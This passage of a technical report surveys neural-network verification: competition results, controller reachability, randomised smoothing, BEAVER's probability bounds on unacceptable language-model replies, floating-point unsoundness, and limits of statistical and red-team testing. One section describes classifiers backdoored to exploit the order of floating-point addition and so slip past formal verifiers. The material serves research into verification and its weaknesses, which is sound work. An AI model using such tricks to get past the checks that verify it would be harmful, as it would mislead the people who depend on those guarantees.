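The wrong answers include violations that a tool reported without supplying a counterexample. Unlike the other tools, SobolBox is a search program with no claim to soundness. It tries well-spread sample points, improves the most extreme ones by local search, and reports that the property holds if it finds no violation. Its developer describes such verdicts as "high-confidence but unsound". On safeNLP, a benchmark of sentence classifiers, it reported that 795 properties held, although at most 433 of the 1,080 could hold, because α,β-CROWN found counterexamples to the rest. Strict scoring penalised SobolBox for only 21 errors on this benchmark, and tolerant scoring for 403.

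α,β-CROWN solved 95 per cent of the instances. All 124 that it left open concern image classifiers. Its lead has to be read with some care, because its own team proposed four of the 16 regular benchmarks, one of them with outside collaborators. But it also did well on problems that other groups had set. On the aircraft networks, α,β-CROWN, NeuralSAT and nnenum each solved all 186 instances within 116 seconds apiece, and α,β-CROWN often needed less than ten. In 2017, Reluplex had spent 110 hours on its 41 proofs of property 1 alone.

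### Size is a poor guide to difficulty

The smallest networks in the competition have a few hundred parameters, and the largest, the image classifier VGG-16, has 138 million. If size determined difficulty, the tools would fail somewhere in between and solve nothing beyond that point. The results of α,β-CROWN show no such limit:

| Benchmark | Parameters | Inputs | Solved by α,β-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|
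| Stability of a drone controller | 275 | 6 | 80 of 80 |
| Aircraft networks (ACAS Xu) | 13,000 | 5 | 186 of 186 |
| Vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 | 125 of 200 |
| CIFAR-100 image classifiers | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 | 129 of 200 |
| Two-level lattice networks | 17,000–67 million | 2 | 32 of 32 |
| VGG-16 | 138 million | 150,528 | 18 of 18 |

Lattice networks can be very large, but they have only two inputs, so a verifier can cut the input square into small pieces. Even SobolBox got all 32 lattice properties right. VGG-16 has many inputs, but some of its 18 properties let only one pixel vary, which probably leaves few ReLUs to split. Other VGG-16 properties let all 150,528 inputs vary. Kaulen and colleagues do not give the size of those changes, so the perfect result does not show that VGG-16 is robust to noticeable changes.

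The vision transformers have about 1/2,000 as many parameters as VGG-16, but every one of their 3,072 inputs may change by 1/255, one step on the usual brightness scale. They also contain operations that are harder to bound than a ReLU. A transformer, the design behind today's language models, computes weighted averages in which the weights depend on the input. It therefore multiplies varying quantities together, and straight lines bound such a product less closely than they bound a ReLU. To keep the task feasible, the proposers used only two or three layers and replaced one standard component with a simpler one. These models classify about 60 per cent of ordinary test images correctly.

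Another benchmark, ReluSplitter, shows that two networks can give the same outputs but differ greatly in how hard they are to verify. It contains networks rewritten to have more unstable ReLUs without changing their outputs, along with some of the original networks. α,β-CROWN solved 78 per cent of the benchmark's instances, PyRAT 35 per cent and nnenum 11 per cent.

### How the choice of instances affects solve rates

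The solve rate of 62.5 per cent for the vision transformers covers only images that simpler methods could not settle. Before the competition, the proposers removed every image for which a standard attack found a counterexample and every image that a simple version of CROWN could verify. The 200 instances are a random selection from the rest, so the solve rate is not the share of all images that are provably safe from small changes. The share of all test images that α,β-CROWN could settle one way or the other must be higher than 62.5 per cent, but the report does not give it.

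For CIFAR-100, the proposers removed the easy proofs but kept some instances with known counterexamples, about 18 per cent of the total, to catch false proofs. The transformer benchmark has almost no such instances, and its proposers warn that it may not reveal unsound verifiers. No tool reported a counterexample on that benchmark, so an error in one of the 125 proofs would probably have gone undetected.

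Two benchmarks address this problem with instances whose answers are known. SAT ReLU turns 100 random logical formulas into networks, much as the NP-completeness proof does. Half of the formulas have a solution, which corresponds to a counterexample, and half have none. α,β-CROWN, NeuralSAT and CORA got all 100 right. PyRAT and nnenum proved only 9 of the 50 true properties, although these networks have at most 35,000 parameters. Both tools proved at least 13 properties of the much larger VGG-16.

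Each of SoundnessBench's 50 instances has a counterexample that its designers hid from the usual search methods, so any reported proof is false. α,β-CROWN, whose team designed the benchmark, found all 50 counterexamples. NeuralSAT found 30 and reported 12 false proofs, while CORA found none and reported 18 false proofs. Strict scoring did not use the known answers, so it awarded NeuralSAT 120 points and CORA 180 points for their false proofs. Tolerant scoring penalised all of these proofs. The organisers say they will explore using known answers in future editions.

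### Networks that control physical systems

VNN-COMP covers open-loop problems, and its closed-loop counterpart is a category of ARCH-COMP, a "friendly competition" that does not rank its participants. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) describes how four tools performed on 12 benchmarks. In each, a network controls a simulated machine whose motion follows known equations. A verifier starts with a set of possible initial states and, for each control step in turn, computes a region that contains every state the machine can reach. Any overestimate at one step carries over to the next, so the region can grow until the verifier can no longer prove anything.

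All four tools proved that a car with neural-network cruise control keeps a safe distance for five seconds after the car in front starts to brake, each in about three seconds of computing or less. Three tools showed that an aeroplane controller violates its specification. Two tools proved that a quadrotor settles at the right height and stays there. CORA took 33 seconds, and CROWN-Reach, which split the set of initial states into 1,024 parts, took 58 minutes. JuliaReach could prove this only for an initial region a hundred times narrower in each of six dimensions.

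In the benchmark closest to the aircraft networks described earlier, nine small networks advise a pilot to climb or descend. The aircraft starts about 130 feet above an intruder and is descending. If the pilot always responds with the middle of the permitted accelerations, the tools can prove that the two aircraft avoid a near collision over ten seconds when the initial descent is 19.5 or 22.5 feet per second. They found near collisions at 25.5 and 28.5. If the pilot instead always chooses the acceleration that brings the aircraft closer to the intruder, the same networks are safe only at 19.5 feet per second, so the result at 22.5 depends on the assumption about the pilot.

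How a tool models the controller's timing can matter just as much. The benchmarks assume that a controller reads the state at fixed intervals and holds its output in between. immrax cannot model this, so it treats the controller as reacting continuously. Under that assumption, it found a violation for a pendulum controller that the other three tools had proved correct.

Two benchmarks have only been partly solved. One is a cart that balances a pole, with a controller that acts every 0.02 seconds, or 500 times in ten seconds. CORA succeeded only after shrinking the initial region to 40 per cent of its width in each of four dimensions, or about a fortieth of its volume. The other is a spacecraft whose speed limit depends on its distance from the craft it approaches. CORA's simulated flights looked stable, but the region it computed grew uncontrollably. JuliaReach proved the property for half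 the original range of initial speeds.

These controllers have at most a thousand nodes, five hidden layers and 12 inputs, far fewer than the largest networks in VNN-COMP. The longest benchmark that a tool proved for the full initial region covers 20 seconds. Sasaki and colleagues report that tools solve almost the same problems as in 2025, although JuliaReach has become much faster. Training a controller to be verifiable helps more than using a faster tool. CORA needed 412 seconds to verify a robot's navigation controller trained in the ordinary way, but only 2.3 seconds for one trained on whole sets of states instead of single points.

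### Weaker guarantees for larger networks

If a network is too large for a proof, developers can sometimes obtain a guarantee that holds with high probability. One method, randomised smoothing, changes the classifier instead of analysing it. The software adds random noise to many copies of the input, runs the network on each and returns the most common label. Cohen and colleagues published the standard form of the guarantee in 2019. Suppose the noise follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ in every coordinate, and the most common label appears with probability at least p, which is more than one half. Then no change to the input shorter than

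R = σ · z(p)

can alter the answer, where z(p) is the value below which a standard normal variable falls with probability p. Length here is the ordinary straight-line distance between two inputs.

The formula follows from a worst case. Shifting the input by a distance d shifts the distribution of its noisy copies by d. The label's probability falls the most if the inputs that receive it lie on one side of a flat boundary and the shift points straight across it. It then falls to the probability that a standard normal variable is below z(p) − d/σ, which stays above one half as long as d is less than R.

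Because p is not known exactly, the tester estimates a lower limit for it from a sample, at a chosen confidence level such as 99.9 per cent, and the guarantee holds at that confidence level. The number of samples also limits the radius R. If 100,000 noisy copies all receive the same label, the lower limit at 99.9 per cent confidence is about 0.99993, and R cannot exceed 3.8σ.

The method requires no knowledge of the network's interior, so it works for networks of any size, provided the tester can run them thousands of times. But the radius may be too small to be of much practical use. With σ = 0.25 and p = 0.99, R is 0.58. Spread evenly over the 150,528 inputs of VGG-16, each on a scale from 0 to 1, this radius allows a change of about 0.4 of a brightness step per input. The guarantee also applies only to the smoothed classifier, not to the original network.

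Conformal prediction gives a probabilistic guarantee. A tester draws 999 inputs at random from the permitted set and records how far the right label's score exceeds the highest other score for each. The chance that the next random draw will have a smaller margin than all 999 is at most one in 1,000, because each of the 1,000 draws is equally likely to have the smallest. The guarantee holds for any network, but only if the next input comes from the same distribution, so it gives no protection against an attacker who searches for inputs that cause errors.

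NNV, from Vanderbilt University, includes a conformal method for large networks that, according to the tool's developers, provides only probabilistic guarantees. The competition report does not record which benchmarks NNV used this method on. On CIFAR-100, NNV reported that 190 of the 200 properties held and found no counterexamples. Tolerant scoring counted 19 of those 190 verdicts as wrong. VNN-COMP has a single category for properties that hold, so its scores do not distinguish deductive proofs from results that hold only with high probability.

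### Bounds for language models

Because a language model can give many replies to the same prompt, *BEAVER* (Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) computes bounds on the probability that a reply is unacceptable. These bounds are certain rather than statistical. The method needs a prompt, a model whose token probabilities are available, and a program that decides whether a finished reply is acceptable.

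BEAVER builds a tree of possible replies, always extending the most probable unfinished one. Suppose a model starts its reply with token A, B or C, with probabilities 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. BEAVER runs the model again after A and finds that the complete reply "A" has probability 0.56. The checking program accepts this reply, so the probability of an acceptable reply is at least 0.56. BEAVER then extends B and finds that the complete reply "B" has probability 0.18. The program rejects it, so the probability of an acceptable reply is at most 0.82. The remaining 0.26 belongs to unfinished replies, which the program might accept or reject once they are complete. Three runs of the model have narrowed the range from 0–1 to 0.56–0.82, and further runs can only narrow it.

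Wadhwa and colleagues prove that no other order of exploring the tree settles every reply above a chosen probability in fewer runs. The order matters because a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10^160 sequences of 32 tokens. The method therefore works only if a few of these sequences have most of the probability.

BEAVER was tested on five models with freely available weights and 4 to 70 billion parameters, with 300 prompts for each of three tasks. The prompts included instructions designed to provoke bad replies. A reply violated privacy if it contained one of 3,294 email addresses from the archive of the company Enron. Code counted as insecure if it matched a set of known patterns, and text counted as toxic if a separate classifier scored it at 0.5 or more. A prompt was classed as risky if BEAVER proved that the chance of a violation exceeded 10 per cent, and safe if it proved that the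 chance was 10 per cent or less. For insecure code, BEAVER proved neither for between 40 and 54 per cent of the prompts, depending on the model. On this task, Llama-3.3-70B had 155 risky prompts, 25 safe and 120 undecided. On toxicity, Gemma-3-12B had 281 risky prompts and one safe one. Each prompt took about two minutes.

BEAVER is much better at proving that a prompt is risky than that it is safe, and a prompt can count as safe even if it may produce insecure code one time in ten. Wadhwa and colleagues also report that BEAVER certified up to 7.6 times as many risky prompts as a sampling method with the same budget. The sampling method also had to provide certainty, which it did by adding up the probabilities of the distinct replies it drew. A tester who accepts a small chance of error can do far better with samples. For example, the budget of 2,500 runs is enough for 78 replies of 32 tokens,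 and if half of them are toxic, the true rate almost certainly exceeds 10 per cent.

A proof about one prompt does not apply to other prompts, so claims about many prompts again depend on sampling. Wadhwa and colleagues drew their 300 prompts at random from a collection that combines ordinary requests with adversarial instructions. They conclude, with 95 per cent confidence, that at least 42 per cent of the collection is risky in the privacy task for every model. Their introduction gives this figure for all three tasks, but their detailed results put the lower bound as low as 27 per cent for insecure code and 14 per cent for toxicity. These figures describe a collection that the researchers wrote, and the share among real users' prompts could be much lower or higher.

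Other certificates for language models cover bias, multi-turn conversations and agents' choice of tools. According to Wadhwa and colleagues, these rely on sampling or randomised smoothing. The closest earlier work gives a guaranteed lower bound on the probability of harmful content, which can prove that a model is unsafe but not that it is safe.

BEAVER's bounds do not establish how a model behaves in general. The replies were at most 32 tokens long, and the computation needed rises steeply with length. The bounds assume that the software draws tokens with exactly the probabilities the network returns, so a product that draws them differently needs a new proof. The bounds also depend on the program that checks the replies, and no such program recognises every harmful reply. When a model writes out its reasoning before answering, the reasoning is too long to explore in full, so Wadhwa and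 colleagues sampled chains of reasoning and bounded only the answers that followed. In the coding task, they examined chains whose draft code passed the security check. For 22 per cent of these chains in one model and 49 per cent in another, the final answer was still proven to have a more than 10 per cent chance of being insecure.

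## Where proofs fail to carry over to the running system

Most of the proofs described so far assume exact arithmetic, cover a single run of a network, and address only the property someone wrote down. A system in use rounds its numbers and runs its network repeatedly, and its users care about more than the written property. Researchers have found failures arising from each of these differences, including near collisions caused by the aircraft networks whose single outputs had passed many formal checks.

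### One sum, two results

Computers usually store numbers in floating-point form, with a fixed number of significant digits and an exponent. Single precision keeps 24 binary digits. It can therefore store every whole number up to 2^24 (16,777,216), but only every second one just above that. Adding 1 to 2^24 gives a number that single precision cannot store, and the usual rounding rule turns it back into 2^24. Double precision keeps 53 digits and has no such trouble. As a result,

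2^24 + 1 − 2^24 = 0 in single precision, and 1 in double precision.

The order matters as well. In single precision, 2^24 − 2^24 + 1 is 1.

A node in a neural network adds up many products, often in no fixed order. Graphics processors work on parts of a sum in parallel, and how they divide it can depend on the hardware, the software library and the number of inputs processed together. Szász and colleagues therefore distinguish a theoretically sound verifier, whose bounds hold for an ideal network that computes with exact real numbers, from a practically sound one, whose bounds hold for every output the deployed network can produce.

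A verifier can be sound in theory, for an ideal network with exact arithmetic, but unsound in practice, for the network a computer actually runs. Suppose a verifier uses single-precision interval arithmetic to bound 1 + 1 + 2^24 − 2^24. Working from left to right, it gets 2, then 2^24 + 2, then 2 again. Single precision can store all of these exactly, so the interval contains only 2, the correct answer for the ideal network. But a computer that starts with 2^24 loses each 1 to rounding and ends up with 0, which lies outside the interval. If the verifier had followed the computer's order and rounded its bounds outwards at each step, its interval would have run from 0 to 4.

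Szász and colleagues show that such cases exist in every standard floating-point format and for every fixed rounding rule, if the computer may add the numbers in any order. More refined methods such as CROWN have the same problem, because they reduce to interval arithmetic when the inputs are constants. Sorting the numbers doesn't solve it either. For example, adding them in decreasing order does not always produce the lowest possible result, and Szász and colleagues suspect that finding the order that does is NP-hard.

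### Networks built to mislead verifiers

To find out whether real tools have this weakness, the researchers hid backdoors in copies of a handwritten-digit classifier. Each backdoor contains a node that computes a sum like the ones above. If the result matches the one produced by a particular precision or order of addition, the network's accuracy falls from 98.11 to 0.11 per cent. The researchers ran the three networks that react to the order of addition in eight environments, combining two software libraries, two kinds of processor and two batch sizes. One network, running in the PyTorch library on a graphics processor, was right 0.11 per cent of the time when it received one image at a time and 98.11 per cent when it received ten.

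They then gave the networks to eight verifiers, one of them in three configurations. A verifier counted as catching a backdoor if it refused to certify any of the first 100 test images.

| What triggers the backdoor | Where it became active | Verifiers that caught it |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | At the precision it was built for | None |
| Order of addition, easiest version | 5 of 8 environments | All |
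| Order of addition, harder version | 1 of 8 environments | DeepPoly, RefinePoly, DeepZ, RefineZono |
| Order of addition, hardest version | None of the 8 | None |

MIPVerify, MN-BaB, β-CROWN and GCP-CROWN missed the harder version. Szász and colleagues attribute the other four tools' success to luck, perhaps because those tools compute wider intervals. The hardest version never behaved incorrectly in the environments they tried. They argue that a verifier should flag it anyway, because nobody can list every order in which a complex computing environment might perform the operations.

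These results matter most to someone who has to certify a network from a supplier they do not trust. They say much less about ordinary networks, because the trigger nodes rely on enormous weights that cancel each other out. A standard result in numerical analysis shows how much this matters. For a single-precision sum of n numbers, added in any order, the rounding error is at most about

(n − 1) · 2^−24 · (|x1| + … + |xn|).

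For 50 products whose absolute values add up to 10, the rounding error can reach about 0.00003. The hardest trigger adds 512 ones, a huge number, and that number's negative. If the huge number is 2^24, the error can be as large as about 1,000, more than the correct answer of 512. Errors also build up from layer to layer, but in an ordinary network, rounding should change the answer only when two scores are almost equal.

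### Counterexamples that depend on the machine

Verifiers look for the worst case, so they often end up at inputs where the network's scores are almost equal. Kaulen and colleagues scored the 2025 competition twice because some counterexamples depended on the machine, a problem they had not noticed in earlier editions. They do not say how many there were, but the results for the sentence classifiers in safeNLP suggest that borderline counterexamples are common. SobolBox had 403 errors there, and 382 of them counted only under tolerant scoring because no tool had supplied a counterexample that clearly broke the property on the evaluation machine. Differences between machines may explain only some of these cases, since a tool can also lose digits when it writes a counterexample to a file.

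Allowing a margin creates a different problem. As Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) point out in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, one tool may correctly prove the original property while another correctly finds a counterexample to the relaxed version. The 2026 rules therefore require a counterexample's input to satisfy the specification exactly, and the organisers run the network on that input with fixed software versions. If the output breaks the property, the counterexample counts in full and refutes any tool that reported a proof. If the output falls short of breaking the property by no more than 0.0001, the tool that submitted the counterexample still gets its points, but the other tools are not penalised. Ladner and colleagues concede that borderline cases may still depend on how the network is run, and that no choice of software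 version or tolerance can remove this dependence.

### Making the arithmetic predictable

For an ordinary network, the simplest remedy is still to prove that the right answer's score exceeds the others by more than the rounding error. The formula above bounds that error for one sum, and a verifier can carry the bounds forward through the layers. This makes the bounds looser, so some true properties will no longer be provable.

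Fixed-point arithmetic removes much of the uncertainty. It stores every number as a whole multiple of a fixed step, so addition is exact in any order, provided the total fits in the available storage. With 32-bit whole numbers, 2^24 + 1 − 2^24 is always 1. The program must still round when it multiplies two numbers and converts the product back to the fixed step, but each rounding error has a known limit. Szász and colleagues mention fixed-point arithmetic as a possible route to practical soundness, but they did not test it. A developer who uses it must show that no sum overflows, and may have to accept a less accurate network.

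Another option is to verify the exact program that will run. If the program always adds in the same order, a verifier can copy that order, along with the program's precision and rounding. Szász and colleagues prove that interval bounds computed this way hold for the deployed network. But the proof may no longer apply after someone updates a library, changes the batch size or replaces the processor. That restriction is manageable for aircraft equipment with frozen software but severe for a chatbot that runs on a changing collection of servers. PyRAT's developers claim that their tool is sound for floating-point arithmetic when it runs on an ordinary processor. Szász and colleagues did not test PyRAT, but they know of no verifier that is sound when the order of addition varies unpredictably.

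Testers can check a network with few input variables more directly. If the software rounds every input to a grid before passing it to the network, the network can receive only finitely many combinations of values, and testers can run it on all of them. This works for a network of any size with any kind of layer, because testers don't need to analyse its internals. If they run the deployed program on the deployed hardware, and it always gives the same output for the same input, their results include its rounding errors. Bak and Tran built on this idea when they analysed the aircraft networks in closed loop.

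### Near collisions in closed loop

The proofs that Katz and colleagues published in 2017 concerned single outputs. Property 3, for instance, guarantees that the network advises some turn when an intruder approaches from straight ahead. It does not specify the direction or require the next advisory to continue the turn. Bak and Tran set out to prove that the aircraft would never come within 500 feet of each other at the same altitude, at any speed in the networks' operating range. They assumed perfect sensors, immediate obedience to advisories and an intruder that flies straight.

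Their method starts from the near collisions and works backwards:

1. Divide all near collisions into 1,267,200 groups, according to the aircraft's relative position, heading, speeds and previous advisory, and whether they are closing vertically.
2. For each group, compute every state the two aircraft could have been in one second earlier.
3. Round these states to a grid, run the networks on each grid point, and keep the states in which the networks would have issued the advisory that leads to the near collision.
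4. Go back another second and repeat, until no states are left or the aircraft are more than 60,760 feet apart, where the system is not yet active.

If no group can be traced back to that distance, the system with rounded inputs is safe, because no encounter that starts there can end in a near collision. If a group can be traced back that far, Bak and Tran replay the encounter with the original networks and unrounded inputs. If the replay is harmless, they make the grid finer and search again.

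The attempted proof failed, usually in less than a minute, because the search found near collisions that also occurred with the original networks. In one case, a fast intruder approaches a slow aircraft, and the system orders a turn as soon as the intruder comes within range, which is too late. Bak and Tran suggest that a longer range might fix this. In a more worrying case, an intruder comes from behind, and the system turns the aircraft back into danger when it is already moving away from the intruder's path.

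In another encounter, which lasts 159 seconds, the advisory changes from "weak left" to "strong right" a few seconds before the near collision, just as the angle to the intruder jumps from −π to π. Both values mean "directly behind", but they are at opposite ends of the network's input range. Bak and Tran consider this jump a likely cause of the failure. None of the ten properties from 2017 compares the advisories on either side of the jump.

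Random simulation would have missed many of these failures. Bak and Tran ran batches of 1.5 million encounters, the number used in the earlier evaluation of the system, and repeated each batch 100 times. When the aircraft stayed at the same altitude, an average of 17 encounters per batch ended in a near collision. When they were closing vertically, the average was 0.07, so more than nine out of ten batches found none. In those 150 million encounters, no failure occurred at an own speed above 343 feet per second, whereas the backward search found one at 964. The simulations drew speeds and angles uniformly, so these counts do not estimate how often near collisions would happen in real traffic.

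The tail chase also shows a weakness in how engineers commonly judge such systems. They compare the number of near collisions with and without the system, so a system that prevents many near collisions can score well even if it causes a few new ones.

Bak and Tran proved that the version with rounded inputs is safe under a narrower range of conditions, in which the aircraft flies at 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second. The proof took 32 minutes and covers only the moments, one second apart, at which the system issues an advisory. Just below this range, at 964 feet per second, the original networks fail. If a manufacturer built the rounding into the product, the proof would cover the controller in use, though Bak and Tran expect this to reduce performance slightly. The proof would still depend on assumptions about sensors, pilots and intruders. An earlier method can allow for sensor error and pilot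 delay, but its demonstration took 227 processor hours even with smaller networks and only one speed for each aircraft.

These failures occurred in research networks that compress an early prototype of ACAS Xu, and they are not evidence of a fault in certified equipment. Bak and Tran did not replay the encounters with the original lookup table, so it is unclear whether the failures come from the table or from the networks' approximation of it.

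### What local robustness leaves out

In the aircraft problem, everyone agrees on what counts as a failure. Object recognition and sentence understanding have no comparably simple rule for what counts as one, so researchers often prove local robustness instead. How useful such a proof is depends on which changes to the input it covers.

In MetaRoom, one of the benchmarks that Kaulen and colleagues describe, a classifier sorts indoor objects seen by a robot's camera into 20 categories. The property to be proved is that the label stays the same when the camera moves slightly along one axis or rotates slightly about another. Typical limits are 0.00001 metres (a hundredth of a millimetre) and 0.00025 degrees in either direction. Covering one metre of movement along that axis would take 50,000 such proofs end to end, and they would still not cover sideways movement, different lighting or a person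 walking past.

The MetaRoom property is stricter than necessary in one respect. It bounds each pixel by the lowest and highest values the pixel takes during the camera movement, and the verifier must consider every combination of values within these bounds. Most of those combinations are images that no camera position would produce. A counterexample may therefore be an impossible image, while a successful proof covers only a tiny movement.

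The safeNLP benchmark applies the same idea to sentences. One of its two classifiers recognises when users ask whether they are talking to a machine, and the other handles medical questions. A separate language model first converts each sentence into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and the classifier receives 30 numbers. For each sentence in the positive class, the proposers generated variants with typing errors, changed words or different phrasing, then drew the smallest box that contained the embeddings of all the variants. The classifier has to label every point in the box as positive.

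A proof of this property covers the variants the proposers generated, but a user's new way of asking the same question may fall outside the box. The box may also contain points that match no sentence, or that match sentences with a different meaning. The proof does not cover the language model that produces the embeddings or the chatbot's reply. All 1,080 properties require a positive answer, so a classifier that labelled every sentence as positive would satisfy all of them. Accuracy on ordinary negative sentences needs a separate check.

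Even with larger boxes around the chosen test points, a proof establishes nothing definite about inputs outside them. If a verifier proves robustness for 90 of 100 test images, the network may still not be robust on the next image. Estimating how often this happens requires a representative sample of images, and the result is a statistical claim rather than a proof.

Some benchmarks describe realistic changes by attaching a second network that generates the images. In one, the generator slants a handwritten digit, and the verifier considers every slant within a certain range. In another, the generator produces the view from a taxiing aircraft, given the aircraft's distance from the centre line, its heading error and two numbers for variation in the surroundings. An engineer can then write a property in terms of positions and angles instead of thousands of pixels. But the proof covers only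 images the generator can produce, so someone still has to show that these resemble the real camera's images.

### Requirements that engineers could write down

Collins Aerospace, a maker of aircraft equipment, had a more manageable problem. Its engineers built a network that estimates the remaining useful life of mechanical bearings from a series of sensor readings. Kaulen and colleagues describe three kinds of property for it:

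- Robustness: the estimate should remain stable when between 2 and 16 of the network's 400 to 800 inputs change by 5 to 40 per cent.
- Monotonicity: the estimate should respond in the expected direction when readings shift by 5 to 20 per cent. Signs of increasing wear, for example, should not lengthen the estimated life.
- If-then: when the readings lie in certain ranges, the estimate should lie in a range that experts expect.

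These properties express what engineers know about bearings, and a violation would be meaningful to a maintenance crew. They work best in combination. *Benchmark* (Kirov and Rollini, 2024) classes stability and monotonicity as non-functional requirements, and neither ensures that the estimate is right. A network that always predicted 500 hours would be perfectly stable, and its estimate would never move in the wrong direction. The if-then properties can rule out such a network because they require different estimates for new and worn bearings.

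The engineers wanted the network to be stable and monotonic everywhere, but this was too hard to verify directly. Kirov, Rollini and colleagues therefore checked these properties around the points of a test dataset (*Formal Verification of a Neural Network Based Prognostics System for Aircraft Equipment*, 2024). They did not establish how closely these local checks approximate the global requirement, leaving that for future work. The if-then properties each cover a whole region of readings, so they do not depend on individual test points.

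Better specification languages can also help. According to Ladner and colleagues, the competition's original file format could not express properties that compare several runs of a network, such as its outputs for two different inputs. Benchmark designers had to build parts of these properties into the network instead. A version of the format released in 2026 allows such comparisons, and that year's competition included 50 instances about monotonicity in the aircraft networks.

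The bearing network was also the test case for *Formal Methods use for Learning Assurance* (ForMuLA), a report published in April 2023 by Collins and the European regulator, EASA. The report concluded that formal methods can provide evidence for several certification objectives, including a model's stability, its robustness and whether it behaves as intended. The test case was fairly forgiving, because maintenance staff use the estimates on the ground and no pilot depends on them in flight. The demonstration combined proofs with statistical techniques, and the report lists the tools' limited scalability as an open problem. MLEAP, an EASA research project on approving machine learning that began in May 2022, examined robustness and two questions that proofs around test points leave open: whether the data are representative and whether a model's performance carries over to new inputs.

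## Statistical testing: what a run without failures supports

Testers estimate how often a system will fail on new inputs by counting failures in a sample, and they often find none. A count of zero can be misleading. In Bak and Tran's simulations of vertically closing aircraft, most batches of 1.5 million encounters contained no near collision, although the networks could fail.

### The 3/n bound

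Suppose a system fails with probability p on each trial, and the trials are independent. The chance of n trials without a failure is then (1 − p)^n. To find out which failure rates a clean run rules out, the tester looks for the p at which such a run would happen only 5 per cent of the time:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05.

Taking logarithms gives n · ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so

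p ≈ 3/n.

A system with a failure rate p above 3/n would fail at least once in n runs with a probability of more than 95 per cent. A tester who sees no failures can therefore claim, at 95 per cent confidence, that p is below 3/n. Medical researchers know this bound as the rule of three. One batch of aircraft encounters without failures supports a rate below two in a million. The rate in the simulation was about one in 21 million, so that claim is true, but it would be false to claim that the system does not fail. *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design* (2026) credits Hanley and Lippman-Hand with the classic 1983 warning that seeing no events does not make the risk zero.

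The 95 per cent confidence level describes the test, not the system. If a developer tests 20 versions that all fail at a rate of exactly 3/n, about one will pass without a failure, and it will be no safer than the others. One failure raises the upper bound to about 4.7/n, and two raise it to about 6.3/n. These values come from the Clopper-Pearson method, which *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) applies to harmful replies. With no failures, the method's lower bound is zero, so the run cannot distinguish a harmless model from a rarely harmful one.

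Now take a chatbot failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations. The chance that a million test conversations will show it at least once is

1 − (1 − 10^−7)^1,000,000 ≈ 0.095,

or about 10 per cent. A 95 per cent chance requires about 30 million. If users then hold a billion conversations, the failure will occur about 100 times. At an assumed cost of one cent to run and check a conversation, 30 million would cost $300,000, which a large developer can afford. Meeting the bound's assumptions is often harder.

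How much a tester can learn from a clean result also depends on which failure rates they want to tell apart. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates this for a benchmark of 520 harmful prompts. A model that produces harm on 1 per cent of such prompts is about 14 times less likely to get a clean result than one that does so on 0.5 per cent. If the two rates are 0.1 and 0.05 per cent, the chances of a clean result are 59 and 77 per cent, so a clean result barely helps the tester tell which model they have.

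Kaur, who works at the research lab of a security company, argues that a better attack helps more than a longer list of prompts. In an invented example, an attack succeeds 90 per cent of the time on unsafe models and 10 per cent on safe ones. One failed attempt is then as informative as about 4,400 prompts in the second comparison. In practice, a tester would need to know how often the attack works on safe models, which published attack success rates do not include.

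### When the assumptions fail

The bound assumes that every failure is noticed, that the trials are independent, and that the system and the mix of situations it faces will be the same in use as in testing. All but one of these assumptions can fail in a way that has a simple correction.

Another program usually decides whether a reply counts as a failure. If it recognises only a share s of failures, a trial produces a recorded failure with probability s·p. Putting s·p in place of p gives

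p < 3/(sn).

Testers can estimate s by feeding the detector known failures. If it recognises 50 out of 50, it may still miss up to 6 per cent, again by the rule of three. But known failures include only the kinds that somebody has already thought of. If the detector never recognises some new kind of failure, s is zero for that kind, and no number of clean trials can put a bound on how often it occurs.

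Clustering reduces the effective number of trials. Suppose a developer generates a million prompts by writing 100 variants of each of 10,000 templates. If all variants of a template behave alike, there are only 10,000 independent trials, and the bound is 3 in 10,000. If the variants behave independently, it is 3 in a million. The correct bound lies somewhere between the two, but a run without failures provides no failures from which to estimate where. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, represent this uncertainty with a second unknown, the probability that a failure is immediately followed by another.

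If no kind of situation is more than k times as common in use as in testing, the failure rate in use is at most k times the rate in testing, so the bound rises from 3/n to 3k/n. If medical questions make up 1 per cent of test conversations and 5 per cent of real ones, for example, k is at least 5. When a kind of conversation never came up in testing, k has no finite value and this method gives no bound. The same is true when an adversary finds a prompt that causes failures and keeps sending it.

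| Situation | 95 per cent bound | After 1 million clean trials |
|---|---|---|
| All assumptions hold | 3/n | 3 per million |
| Detector catches half the failures | 3/(sn), s = 0.5 | 6 per million |
| Some situations are five times as common in use | 3k/n, k = 5 | 15 per million |
| 10,000 groups, each behaving as one trial | 3/10,000 | 300 per million |
| System changed after testing | None without a further argument | – |

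The corrections multiply, so if the detector also misses whole groups at a time, the first three problems in the table together weaken the bound by a factor of 1,000, to 3 per thousand.

Strictly, changing the system resets n, the number of failure-free trials, to zero, because those trials tested a different system. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, point out that even a repair can introduce a new fault, and that there is no limit to how much worse it can make the software. Repeating the old tests helps less than it seems to, since the developer chose a repair that passes them. The problem is worse for a language model because retraining can change every weight, whereas in ordinary software a programmer can often show that a repair touches only a few functions.

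### Why testing alone cannot show very high reliability

Littlewood and Strigini were writing about systems such as flight controls, which are commonly required to have fewer than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. By the rule of three, demonstrating this would take 3 billion failure-free hours, or about 340,000 years. Running many copies at once shortens the wait, but not nearly enough. Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, consider a stricter requirement, a failure probability of one in a billion for a ten-hour flight. With 10,000 copies running day and night, the first failure would take 114 years on average to appear, and a good estimate needs far more than one failure.

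One option is to repair each fault as it appears and use a reliability growth model to extrapolate the improvement. Butler and Finelli tried this on data from six programs. In one, the failure probability per input was 0.98 after the first repair and 0.0008 after the sixth. If that trend continued, the program would meet the requirement after 23 repairs, but finding the 23rd fault would take about 340,000 years of testing because each fault is rarer than the last.

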